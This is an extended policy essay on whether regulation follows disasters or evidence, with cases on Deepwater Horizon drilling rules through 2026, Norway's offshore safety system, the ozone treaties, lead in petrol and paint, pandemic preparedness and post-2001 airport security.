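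In 2012, former members of the commission gave Congress a D for its response, and their co-chairman Bob Graham complained that it had not enacted "one piece of legislation to make drilling safer" (Insurance Journal (2012)). The next year they gave the administration a B, the industry a B-minus and Congress a D-plus (Efstathiou, *Panel Report Card*). The grades reflected how far each had followed the commission's own advice, but the former members also thought that drilling had become safer.

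### The bill that stalled

A law looked likely for a few weeks. On 30 June 2010 the Senate energy committee approved an offshore reform bill without opposition, and in July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved stricter standards for blowout preventers by 48 to 0. House leaders then combined several committees' work in a larger bill. It would also have removed the liability cap, charged oil companies a new fee and paid for land conservation. The House passed it on 30 July by only 209 to 193. This is the pattern Kahn suggested, in which sponsors use a disaster to ask for more and so lose votes.

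The Senate's version, which also removed the liability cap, never reached a vote. Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states argued that unlimited liability would drive small companies out of the Gulf, and senators also disagreed about when to end the moratorium. Majority leader Harry Reid put off the vote until September, and in November Republicans won control of the House.

The moratorium had made it politically harder to pass a law. The Alaskans who suffered most from the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill were mainly fishermen and coastal communities, but in Louisiana the oil industry employed many of the victims' neighbours and relatives. The administration estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium had temporarily reduced employment in the region by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a Republican staff report for the House Oversight Committee, recorded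 that business owners were still complaining about slow permits.

The same region's politicians supported the RESTORE Act, which Congress passed in mid-2012 as part of a transport bill. It sends 80 per cent of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the five Gulf states, and later settlements made that share worth about $5.3 billion. The act contains no drilling-safety rules, so it cost the oil industry nothing beyond what the courts were already going to make it pay.

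### A short change in public opinion

The spill temporarily reduced public support for offshore drilling. In February 2010, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured allowing more oil and gas drilling in US waters. Support fell to 54 per cent in May and 44 per cent in June, when 52 per cent were opposed. It recovered to 57 per cent in March 2011 and 65 per cent a year later.

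Gallup asked whether protecting the environment or producing energy should come first. Energy led by 50 to 43 per cent in March 2010, the environment led by 55 to 39 per cent in late May, and energy led again, by 50 to 41 per cent, in March 2011. Petrol prices rose sharply in early 2011, so fading memory of the spill is probably not the only reason opinion shifted back. Supporters of a law had clear public backing for only a few months, whereas the Oil Pollution Act took almost 17 months to pass after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though a bill had already been written.

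### Weighing the explanations

The lack of a ready bill explains less than the history of the 1990 act suggests. Two committees agreed on the core of a safety law within three months, so drafting one was not especially hard. A ready bill might still have saved time, since Congress had only about eight months before a new House took over. Mulkern quotes a former Republican committee lawyer who similarly said that negotiators could work on into 1990 because 1989 was not an election year.

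Party conflict explains more of the failure to pass a law. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, a Republican president wanted to look green before his re-election campaign, and moderates in both parties were used to compromise. In 2010 Republicans apparently saw little political risk in defending the liability cap only months after the spill. But the parties agreed on blowout preventers in committee and on the RESTORE Act in 2012, so the conflict was mostly about who would bear the costs. Oil jobs in the Gulf states strengthened the opposition and led some of Reid's fellow Democrats to withhold their votes.

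Interior's ability to act alone best explains why the safety provisions had so little urgency. Only Congress could set up the 1990 compensation fund, tax oil to pay for it and decide what happened to state laws. Interior already had the power to regulate drilling, so by October 2010 senators who cared about blowout preventers could see new rules in force. But raising the liability cap needed a law, and party conflict and oil-state interests better explain why that failed.

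### The rules and the agencies in 2026

Interior finished its main technical response, the well-control rule, in 2016, six years after the accident. The rule combined the requirements for blowout preventers and well design and adopted ten newer industry standards, according to the *Regulatory Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It required preventers on the seabed to have two shear rams, much as the 2001 study had recommended 15 years earlier. It also required equipment to centre the pipe before cutting it, which addressed a problem that only the accident had made clear.

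Since then the rule has changed with the party in power:

- In 2019, under President Trump, BSEE loosened parts of the rule, having argued in BSEE's *Regulatory Reform* that its own engineers had drawn on experience with the original. By its own count it left more than four-fifths of the provisions alone.
- In 2023, under President Biden, it restored some of what it had removed. Among other things, companies had to start investigating a failed preventer within 90 days instead of 120.
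- In January 2025 Trump returned to office and ordered a review of energy rules. The department's follow-up order specifically called for the suspension, revision or rescission of the 2023 rule (BSEE (2025)).
- In February 2026 BSEE proposed going back to 120 days, along with other changes, in BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

So far these revisions have been modest and have kept the requirement for a second shear ram. In August 2026 Interior also proposed loosening a separate 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including its requirements for real-time monitoring of blowout preventers (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

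The reorganisation has fared worse than the rules. On 10 July 2026 the Interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order merging BOEM and BSEE into a Marine Minerals Administration. The merger took legal effect immediately, though the two bureaus keep their operating powers during a phased transition (Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*). One director now oversees both seabed leasing and safety enforcement, as was the case at the MMS. The office that collects the revenue is not part of the merger.

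Interior says the merger will cut duplication and has promised "no regulatory rollbacks" during the transition. The offshore industry's trade association told Rigzone that having two agencies apply the same statute caused delays (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). Senior Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation days before the order (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Burgum did not need their consent because Congress had never written the 2011 separation into law, as the House bill of July 2010 would have done.

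### Norway

Norway separated the same functions in 2004 and has kept them apart. Its safety system grew out of accidents. In 1977 a well on the Ekofisk field blew out and leaked for about a week, and in March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The government then made companies responsible for showing that they controlled their own risks, an approach its regulator had begun to develop in the late 1970s. Britain made a similar change after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, but the United States largely ignored it, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Regulatory Failures*.

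No disaster immediately preceded the 2004 reform. Until then, a single directorate had managed Norway's oil resources and supervised safety. Relations between companies, unions and the regulator became strained in the late 1990s, when the unions argued that cost-cutting was making work more dangerous. The regulator responded by measuring the risk, and has tracked gas leaks, well-control incidents and other near misses each year since 2000. The government then moved safety supervision into a separate agency. This fits the evidence hypothesis, though the memory of the Kielland disaster may have made Norwegians more willing to act on the evidence.

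Norway's system does not prevent every serious failure. In November 2004 gas blew out beneath the Snorre A platform with more than 200 people on board, and only luck and the crew's work kept it from igniting. In May 2010, while oil was still flowing from Macondo, the crew of the Gullfaks C platform lost control of a well and took weeks to secure it. Norway also differs from the United States in ways that a reorganisation cannot copy, because the state owns most of the largest oil company and the law gives unions a formal role in safety. But Norwegian regulators record such near misses in the same annual series that led to the 2004 reform, while companies in the United States had no duty to report them until after the Deepwater Horizon.

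## When has evidence moved policy without a disaster?

Governments have acted ahead of disaster on the ozone layer, lead in petrol and pandemic influenza, as Norway did with its 2004 reform. If governments responded only to shocks, such reforms should be very rare. But a smaller event, a court or a change in an industry's interests may have prompted these actions more than the evidence did.

### The ozone layer

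In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and many foams, would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, which would probably cause more skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone or identified anyone harmed by it.

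The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Sprays were the easiest use to give up because manufacturers could switch to cheaper hydrocarbon gases and many consumers were already avoiding CFC sprays. Governments did little about refrigerators and foams, for which industry had no ready substitute.

The evidence then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and in 1984 it cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Diplomats kept working anyway through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. The conference also asked UNEP to prepare a protocol to control CFCs, for adoption in 1987 if possible.

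Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

People disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. According to The Option Space, the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years, until the hole acted as a warning shot when institutions, substitutes and political support were in place. This account omits the aerosol bans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates relied on models of the whole atmosphere and kept Antarctica out of the talks because nobody yet knew what had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed air currents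 or the solar cycle. NASA flew research aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987. On 30 September, two weeks after the signing, it announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

The treaty's date and terms support Benedick. Governments had set the 1987 target before they knew about the hole, and a 50 per cent cut suits a slow global loss better than a sudden collapse over one continent. But ministers had seen the satellite pictures, which may have made them more willing to sign. The hole's effect is clearer after scientists settled its cause. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. The evidence was probably enough to produce a treaty without the hole, which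 helped to tighten it.

The hole was also a poor focusing event by Birkland's standards, because it had developed over about a decade and only people with instruments could detect it. It more closely resembled the rapidly building indicators that DeLeo and his co-authors placed between ordinary statistics and disasters.

A lawsuit and a change in commercial interests mattered too. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group behind the Alar report, sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement set deadlines for the agency. American producers now faced limits at home that their European rivals might escape, and in September 1986 they announced their support for an international agreement. The Option Space credits DuPont's support to the profitable alternatives it had developed. But DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed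 it in 1986, so the substitutes seem to have been as much a result of expected regulation as a cause of it.

### Lead in petrol

The disaster involving lead in petrol came half a century before the rules. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2004), in *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions*, describe how American companies began making tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, in the early 1920s. Fifteen workers eventually died and hundreds more fell ill. The manufacturer suspended production, and the Surgeon General gave a panel seven months to investigate. The panel found "no good grounds" for a ban, though it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure. The additive was back on sale within months of the report. For decades afterwards, the industry funded most of the research, and its leading medical expert, Robert Kehoe, insisted that critics prove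 the public was at risk.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the newly created EPA the power to limit any fuel additive that endangered health or damaged pollution controls. Lead endangered health and also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were preparing to fit. Barry Nussbaum, a former EPA statistician, told Mother Jones (2017) that converters were the original reason for introducing unleaded petrol, which the EPA made filling stations sell. But in late 1973, after a federal court had given it 30 days to decide, the agency also ordered refiners to remove about 80 per cent of the lead from petrol overall. It gave health as the reason, though it admitted that it could not quantify the benefits. The industry sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, deciding that the EPA could act on a serious risk without proving that petrol had harmed anybody.

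Better data came later, partly by luck, when a national health survey happened to measure Americans' blood lead between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were cutting the lead in petrol. Blood lead fell along with the lead in petrol and followed its seasonal rises and falls. Nussbaum charted similar data for children in 1979, when President Carter was considering halting the programme because it reduced the amount of petrol refiners could make from each barrel of oil. By Nussbaum's account, Carter decided to continue it after seeing how high the levels were among black and Hispanic children.

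President Reagan's administration reviewed the rules on lead in petrol in 1981. All sides expected it to relax them, but the EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, attributes this to public opposition and a shift in refiners' views. Companies that had already invested in making unleaded petrol did not want the rules relaxed for their competitors. A new trading scheme allowed small refineries to buy lead allowances from companies that did not need them. The makers of the lead additive tried to reverse the programme in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the campaign group EDF (2011).

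### The sums behind the 1985 rule

In March 1983 the head of the EPA resigned during a scandal over Superfund. Her successor, William Ruckelshaus, and his deputy wanted to show that cost–benefit analysis, which Reagan had made compulsory for major rules, could support regulation as well as block it. They chose lead, where the agency's existing policy was falling short. In 1982 the agency had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but by 1985 it expected 35.7 billion, according to EPA (1985), largely because many drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars designed for unleaded.

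In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated the effects of the EPA cutting the lead limit for leaded petrol from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon. Their estimates include figures for 1986, the first full year of the lower limit.

| Effect of the lower limit in 1986 | $ million (1983 prices) |
|---|---|
| Medical care and extra teaching avoided for children | 600 |
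| Less pollution from cars with ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |

The estimate of benefits to children assumes that the rule would keep 172,000 children from exceeding 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which federal health officials recommended follow-up. Savings would be about $900 per child in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, or about $600 million in total. This leaves out any lasting damage to the children and any benefit to those already below the threshold.

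The savings on maintenance, mainly from longer-lasting exhausts and spark plugs, were larger than the whole cost of the rule, so it would have been worthwhile even if lead had harmed no children. Drivers had not switched on their own partly because filling stations charged a much larger premium for unleaded petrol than the difference in production costs justified.

Schwartz and colleagues also calculated that lower blood pressure in middle-aged men would add $5.9 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing about 5,000 deaths. The EPA published this figure but did not rely on it, because the studies behind it were too new. In March 1985 it adopted the 0.10 limit, effective January 1986. Congress later banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

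Ackerman and colleagues object that people give this analysis too much credit. It relied on blood measurements that showed a clear trend only because the 1973 rule had already removed so much lead. If the EPA had waited in 1973 for proof that the benefits exceeded the costs, they argue, it might still be waiting. They criticise cost–benefit analysis in general, but the dates support them here. The calculation helps explain why the EPA went so much further in 1985, but the larger first cut was based on a precautionary judgement that Congress and the courts had allowed the agency to make.

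### Preparing for a pandemic

American officials began to plan for a pandemic when H5N1 bird flu had infected few people. The strain killed about half of the people known to have caught it but did not pass easily between humans. DeLeo (2010), in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems*, uses it as an example of a problem that has not yet substantially harmed the population whose government is considering it. He proposes extending Birkland's idea of a focusing event to cover such problems.

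In November 2005 President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and Congress had provided about $6 billion by the following summer. Congress also passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protected vaccine makers from lawsuits, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which put the health secretary in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies.

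DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, thinks the slow increase in cases helped by giving advocates time to develop proposals and assemble votes. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, cases rose so fast that officials concentrated on managing the crisis and devised few new laws. However, Congress largely ignored the smaller Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s, which also built up gradually. DeLeo therefore claims that slow-building evidence often fails to attract attention, but that when it does attract attention, new laws are more likely than after a sudden surge. This claim rests on a handful of outbreaks, though the COVID-19 laws of 2020 also fit it, since they paid for relief and left institutions largely as they were.

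Other events probably helped. In October 2004 the United States lost about half its expected supply of ordinary flu vaccine because of contamination at a factory in Liverpool. Hurricane Katrina, which struck two months before Bush published his strategy, made his administration look unprepared. But the health department had issued a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, before both, so these events are more likely to explain the strategy's speed and budget than the idea for it. No industry stood to lose much, and vaccine makers wanted the protection from lawsuits.

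The laws lasted longer than the funding. The government used the 2005 act to shield the makers of COVID-19 vaccines from liability, but by then it had still not replaced most of the masks it took from the national stockpile in 2009. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, Murphy quotes DeLeo's complaint that legislators expect officials to ward off threats but do not give them the money to prepare.

### What the cases have in common

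| | A number to track | A cheap substitute | A body already responsible | A deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol bans, 1978 | Predicted loss of ozone | Yes | Yes, several US agencies | No firm one |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Predicted loss of ozone | In development | UNEP, and the EPA at home | The 1987 target and the lawsuit |
| Lead in petrol, 1973–85 | Blood lead, from 1976 | Yes | The EPA | The court's 30 days in 1973 |
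| Bird flu, 2005–06 | Human cases | Not needed | The health department | None |

Numbers let outsiders see whether a policy is working, as the EPA's forecasts of lead use did, and they help most when both sides accept them. DeLeo notes that people rarely dispute disease counts, whereas opponents of climate policy challenge even average temperatures. *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators* adds that numbers still depend on political actors to put them on the agenda.

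A cheap substitute weakens opposition to regulation and can split it. In the ozone and lead cases, a modest early measure, or the threat of one, led some companies to invest in alternatives, which gave them a reason to support stricter rules. The EPA already had power over fuel additives, so it could act on lead without a new law, as the Interior Department did after Deepwater Horizon.

Deadlines are the least consistent of the four conditions. Governments can ignore them, and NASA missed the one in the 2005 asteroid act. They work best when nobody can postpone them, as with the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers had known for decades that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, but most organisations put off the repairs until the late 1990s. Governments and companies around the world then spent hundreds of billions of dollars to finish them on time.

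### Lead paint in old houses

All these cases are successes, and any feature they share may be just as common among failures. Lead paint in old American houses is a good comparison with lead in petrol because the poison, the blood measurements and the country are the same.

Doctors knew early in the twentieth century that paint was poisoning children, and in 1921 an international labour convention restricted the use of white lead indoors. The United States did not join it. American regulators banned lead from household paint in 1978, by which time manufacturers had good substitutes, but the old paint stayed on the walls. Congress had passed a law against it in 1971 and soon gave the federal housing department the job of removing the danger from the housing it supported. In 1983 an appeals court ruled that the department's rules fell short of the law's requirements. Schwartz (1994) reported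 that the department had still made little progress. According to the department's 2018–19 survey, about 35 million homes still contained lead paint.

Old paint had a number, a responsible body and even a court ruling, but no cheap remedy. Removing lead from petrol cost more than $500 million a year, but a limited number of refineries paid this and could pass it on at a fraction of a cent or a few cents a gallon. Removing old paint would cost billions, and landlords, homeowners or taxpayers would have to pay for it one house at a time. For new paint, where a substitute for lead existed, lead was banned and the ban lasted.

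Schwartz, who led the EPA's 1985 study, says another reason the EPA succeeded is that it put a dollar value on the benefits, which settled the argument over cost and left only the timing to debate. He has an interest in crediting that study, but he may be partly right. Still, the housing department could not have used a similar calculation for paint to decide who should pay.

### How common is policy without a disaster?

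Nobody has a reliable count of the times evidence has changed hazard policy without a disaster. A study of 85 countries by Nohrstedt and colleagues may be the best clue. Most governments in the study reported better disaster policies, regardless of how severe their own recent disasters had been. Many of the improvements may have come from the United Nations plan, which gave officials a list of goals to report on, though disasters abroad could also have influenced officials.

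Much evidence-led policy is also too routine to attract attention. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years, whether or not there has been a disaster. Several governments also passed AI laws before any major AI incident. Dramatic changes are rarer. EPA's own review of 15 of its economic analyses found that three had identified improvements worth more than $10 billion in total, of which the lead rule accounted for $6.7 billion. Like Jones and Baumgartner, the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Why Isn't Government Policy More Preventive?* points to limited attention, which helps to explain why policymakers support prevention in principle more often than they act on it.

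Studies that start from a list of disasters also make such policies look rarer than they are, because they miss rules that no disaster preceded. In the 1980s, Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and were surprised to find that nobody had carefully described how regulators dealt with such risks. They concluded that the process was more intelligent than they had expected and included testing for dangers early and assuming the worst when in doubt.

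A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm. In 1974 biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. Morone and Woodhouse found that thousands of experiments had since caused no known health problems. The guidelines may have prevented an accident, or the danger may have been small from the start. The same uncertainty applies to the repairs made for the year 2000 computer problem, because countries that had spent little on them also had few serious failures. Some of these countries may have benefited from software that others had fixed, or had fewer computers that could fail.

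The record of ignored warnings is also incomplete. People remember the officials who ignored warnings about Three Mile Island because the accident happened. When officials ignore a warning and nothing goes wrong, researchers have as little reason to study the decision as to study a prevented disaster.

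## Are policies made after a shock good ones, and do they last?

Some good policies made after a shock end within a few years, while some poor ones last for decades. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped American towns make buildings safer before the next earthquake or flood. Early results looked promising, but President George W. Bush's administration ended the programme in 2001. Screeners at US airports made passengers take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025, because a man had tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001. From about 2011 they exempted young children, older people and travellers the government had vetted in advance. Most other countries managed without such a rule.

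### Haste and old proposals

Critics of crisis laws object first that they are made too quickly. Regulation scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that lawmakers usually blame regulation after a disaster and then act on incomplete facts. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), they add that many politicians use the occasion to promote pet projects that had stalled for lack of public support. Giannetti (2026) writes that politicians and regulators may be similarly tempted after financial crises to add poorly designed rules to the old ones in order to look decisive.

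FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security fits this criticism well. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 revealed little wrong with emergency management. Local services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and the more plausible failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless put FEMA into the new department and gave its preparedness work to a separate office there, then returned that work to FEMA in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Birkland thinks FEMA was already in decline before the attacks, and he accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger agency.

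But a pet project may also be a sound proposal that nobody had made time for. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists a government's earlier investment in blocked reforms among the factors that make a crisis more likely to produce significant rather than cosmetic change. The oil-spill fund of 1990, which its sponsors had promoted for 14 years, was a pet project of this kind.

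A proposal's age therefore doesn't show whether its supporters are being opportunistic. It matters more whether the proposal addresses something the disaster revealed. The oil-spill fund addressed the cost of spills like the Exxon Valdez's. By contrast, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland notes that Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used the 2001 attacks to push for an invasion of Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks.

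### What counts as learning

In the same 2013 paper Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns:

1. Policy changes abruptly, and nobody tries to learn from the event first. His example is the USA Patriot Act.
2. Officials publish a weak investigation that states the obvious or covers their tracks, such as the White House report on Katrina.
3. An investigation and a policy change both take place, but the change has little to do with the findings. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, came two days before the commission on the 2001 attacks.
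4. Investigators do careful work and nothing changes, as after some air accidents.
5. Careful work leads to a matching change. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigators' report led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and to guard against falling foam.

Birkland counts only the fifth pattern as learning. He calls the reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents" because officials write them largely for show.

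Judging a policy by whether it followed a post-disaster investigation can be unfair to a decision whose groundwork was done before the disaster. After Three Mile Island, regulators issued the instruction about emergency pumps long before any inquiry reported. Read strictly, the standard would class this as acting without an investigation, yet the instruction was right, because Bert Dunn had worked out the reason for it a year earlier. A fairer test would count investigations done before or after the event.

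In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland looked for signs of learning in American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes. He found that the idea of mitigation, which means acting before a disaster to reduce its damage, had entered federal law. But he saw no sign yet that it had changed how federal, state and local officials behaved.

### Judging a regulator by its disasters

After a crisis, people often feel that officials should have known about the risk and done more. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, calls this feeling "policy regret" and notes that it tends to come with an impulse for major reform. After Katrina, for example, a congressional inquiry found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe ones.

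People will also feel policy regret after sound decisions. Suppose a precaution would cost $50 million a year and prevent a disaster that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year and would do $2 billion of damage. The expected saving is only $20 million a year, so officials should turn the precaution down. If they turn down 30 such precautions against unrelated disasters, the chance that at least one of the disasters happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An inquiry would then find that officials had rejected a precaution that would have prevented the disaster.

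Carrigan and Coglianese reach a similar conclusion from the example of oil drilling. Only a ban removes the risk of a spill, so a spill can happen even when regulation works as intended. They argue that politicians should find out whether regulation failed before they rebuild it. By contrast, Black's *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* examines five disasters that the design or operation of regulation helped cause.

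How the regulator acted before a disaster is the best guide to whether the disaster resulted from a reasonable risk. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, failed to follow up its own tests of blowout preventers. It is hard to defend that failure as taking a reasonable risk.

Even when regulation has failed, reformers can misjudge why. After the financial crisis, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, governments reorganised agencies that had combined regulation with other goals. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* disputes the popular claim that such agencies fail simply because their goals conflict. If he is right, splitting up the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, may have done less for safety than the new drilling rules did.

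### Airport security before and after 2001

Until 2001, airlines in the United States hired private contractors to screen passengers. In 2000 the General Accounting Office reported that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1996 to certify the screening companies, but the FAA had still not issued the final rule by the attacks of 11 September 2001.

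The Aviation and Transportation Security Act became law in November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Senate passed its version 100 to 0, and the House argued mainly about whether screeners should work for the government. Most of the measures that followed had precedents.

| Measure | Before the attacks | Afterwards | Did it address how the hijackers succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
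| Federal screeners | The Senate had backed a federal force in the early 1970s | They took over at nearly all airports by late 2002 | Partly: the old rules had allowed small knives |
| Explosives checks on all checked bags | Congress had pressed for better detection since the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 | Congress set a deadline of December 2002 and then gave some airports longer | No: the hijackers had no bombs in their luggage |
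| Reinforced cockpit doors | The Israeli airline El Al used them, but the FAA did not require them | The FAA required them by April 2003 | Yes |
| Air marshals | A programme from the hijackings of the 1960s and 1970s, with 33 marshals left | The government hired thousands | Partly |

The older rules show how officials can prepare for the previous disaster. On the morning of the September 11 attacks, the airlines' passenger checks flagged about half of the 19 hijackers. But the rules were a response to bombs in luggage, so staff only held back those passengers' suitcases until they had boarded.

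The aviation security measures adopted in 2001 differ greatly in value. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated in 2008 that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, and air marshals about $180 million. Both figures depend on guesses about how often terrorists would have succeeded without the measures, but the gap is so wide that the doors are very probably better value.

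The baggage checks support both sides of the argument about crisis laws, because they had little to do with the attacks of 2001 but completed work that had dragged on for more than a decade after an earlier disaster. Screening has been more disappointing, as undercover testers in 2015 reportedly got banned items past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody has hijacked an American airliner since 2001, but passengers and crews now fight back, so it is hard to know how much any official measure has helped.

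### Attention, money and rollback

Attention usually fades first, as it did in Congress after Three Mile Island. A law can outlast that attention and still have little effect, because officials may not spend much on it or may treat its requirements as paperwork.

From 1988 the Stafford Act let the federal government give states money for mitigation equal to 10 per cent of what it spent on repairing public facilities after a disaster. Birkland reports that this mitigation spending came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief between 1988 and mid-1996. States had to write mitigation plans to qualify, but many of the plans had no connection to the projects that followed. The money also arrived only after a disaster, when residents wanted to rebuild quickly. In 2000 Congress created a separate fund for mitigation before disasters, but gave it little money. This looks like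 a poor choice, since a 2005 study found that each dollar spent on mitigation saved four dollars.

Project Impact shows how easily a government can drop a programme. In February 2001 an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, and local supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage in Seattle. The administration called it ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. The programme was too new for anyone to prove its value. Birkland also points out that it was the idea of FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, and Congress had not required it.

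In finance, rollback has taken about a decade. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and experts still disagree about whether the original rules would have saved it. The Atlantic Council reports that a wider rewrite of the post-crisis rules is now under way and that people disagree about whether it goes too far.

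However, policy does not always get worse when rules are loosened. In a Columbia SIPA interview, Groll, who took part in a 2017 review of the rules, said that the financial system seemed safer but that nobody was calling the rules efficient. He thought their complexity was creating some risk.

Nobody has calculated how often reforms made after a shock last. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 428 studies in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* and called the link between crisis and policy change "fragile", both in theory and as something researchers can test. Their coding scheme records the type and size of each change but not how long it lasted.

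### Which responses resist decay?

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2020) describes responses to crises that range from cosmetic measures that mask inaction to stronger incentives, disclosure requirements, new institutions and tighter standards. Wiener, one of the editors, also lists personnel changes, higher penalties, research funding and handing work to private bodies such as insurers. In the closing chapter, he and his co-editors examine how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does, so they chose cases in which some change had usually followed.

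The categories describe the form of a response, and a reorganisation or a new standard can be cosmetic. A response may also be impossible to classify until years later. In 2014, Balleisen asked whether the response to Deepwater Horizon was cosmetic, while warning that crisis-driven change often takes a decade or more. The well-control rule came in 2016.

The form of a response does seem to affect how long it lasts:

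| Form | Example | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Programme started by an agency | Project Impact, 1997 | Ended in 2001 |
| Reorganisation by order of the Interior secretary | The split of the MMS, completed in 2011 | Interior ordered a merger of the two successor bureaus in July 2026 |
| Agency created by law, with its own passenger fee | Transportation Security Administration, 2001 | Still operates, though Congress has diverted part of the fee since 2013 |
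| Tax with an expiry date | Superfund tax, 1980 | Lapsed at the end of 1995 and returned only from 2022 |
| Duty to report | Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | The EPA loosened it in 2006, and Congress reversed this in 2009 |
| Liability rule | Superfund's rule that polluters pay for clean-up, 1980 | Still in force, with some exemptions |

Six examples are weak evidence, but there is reason to expect this pattern. An administration can revoke an earlier one's orders by itself, but repealing a law takes a majority in both chambers. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending a much larger grant programme for work before disasters. This one had a basis in law. States sued, and in December a federal judge ruled that FEMA could not end it by itself.

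When companies must report information, people such as journalists and those who live near factories come to use it and notice if it stops. Liability needs no yearly budget, and people who stand to gain from it can enforce it in court. But inflation can weaken liability with a fixed dollar cap, as it did with the $75 million cap in the Oil Pollution Act.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik came to a similar view in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows American reforms after Congress passed them. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but Congress soon began opening new ones. Airline deregulation lasted because it abolished the agency that had set fares and because airlines then invested in the new system. Industry support also helps explain why INPO, which has no legal powers, has lasted since 1979.

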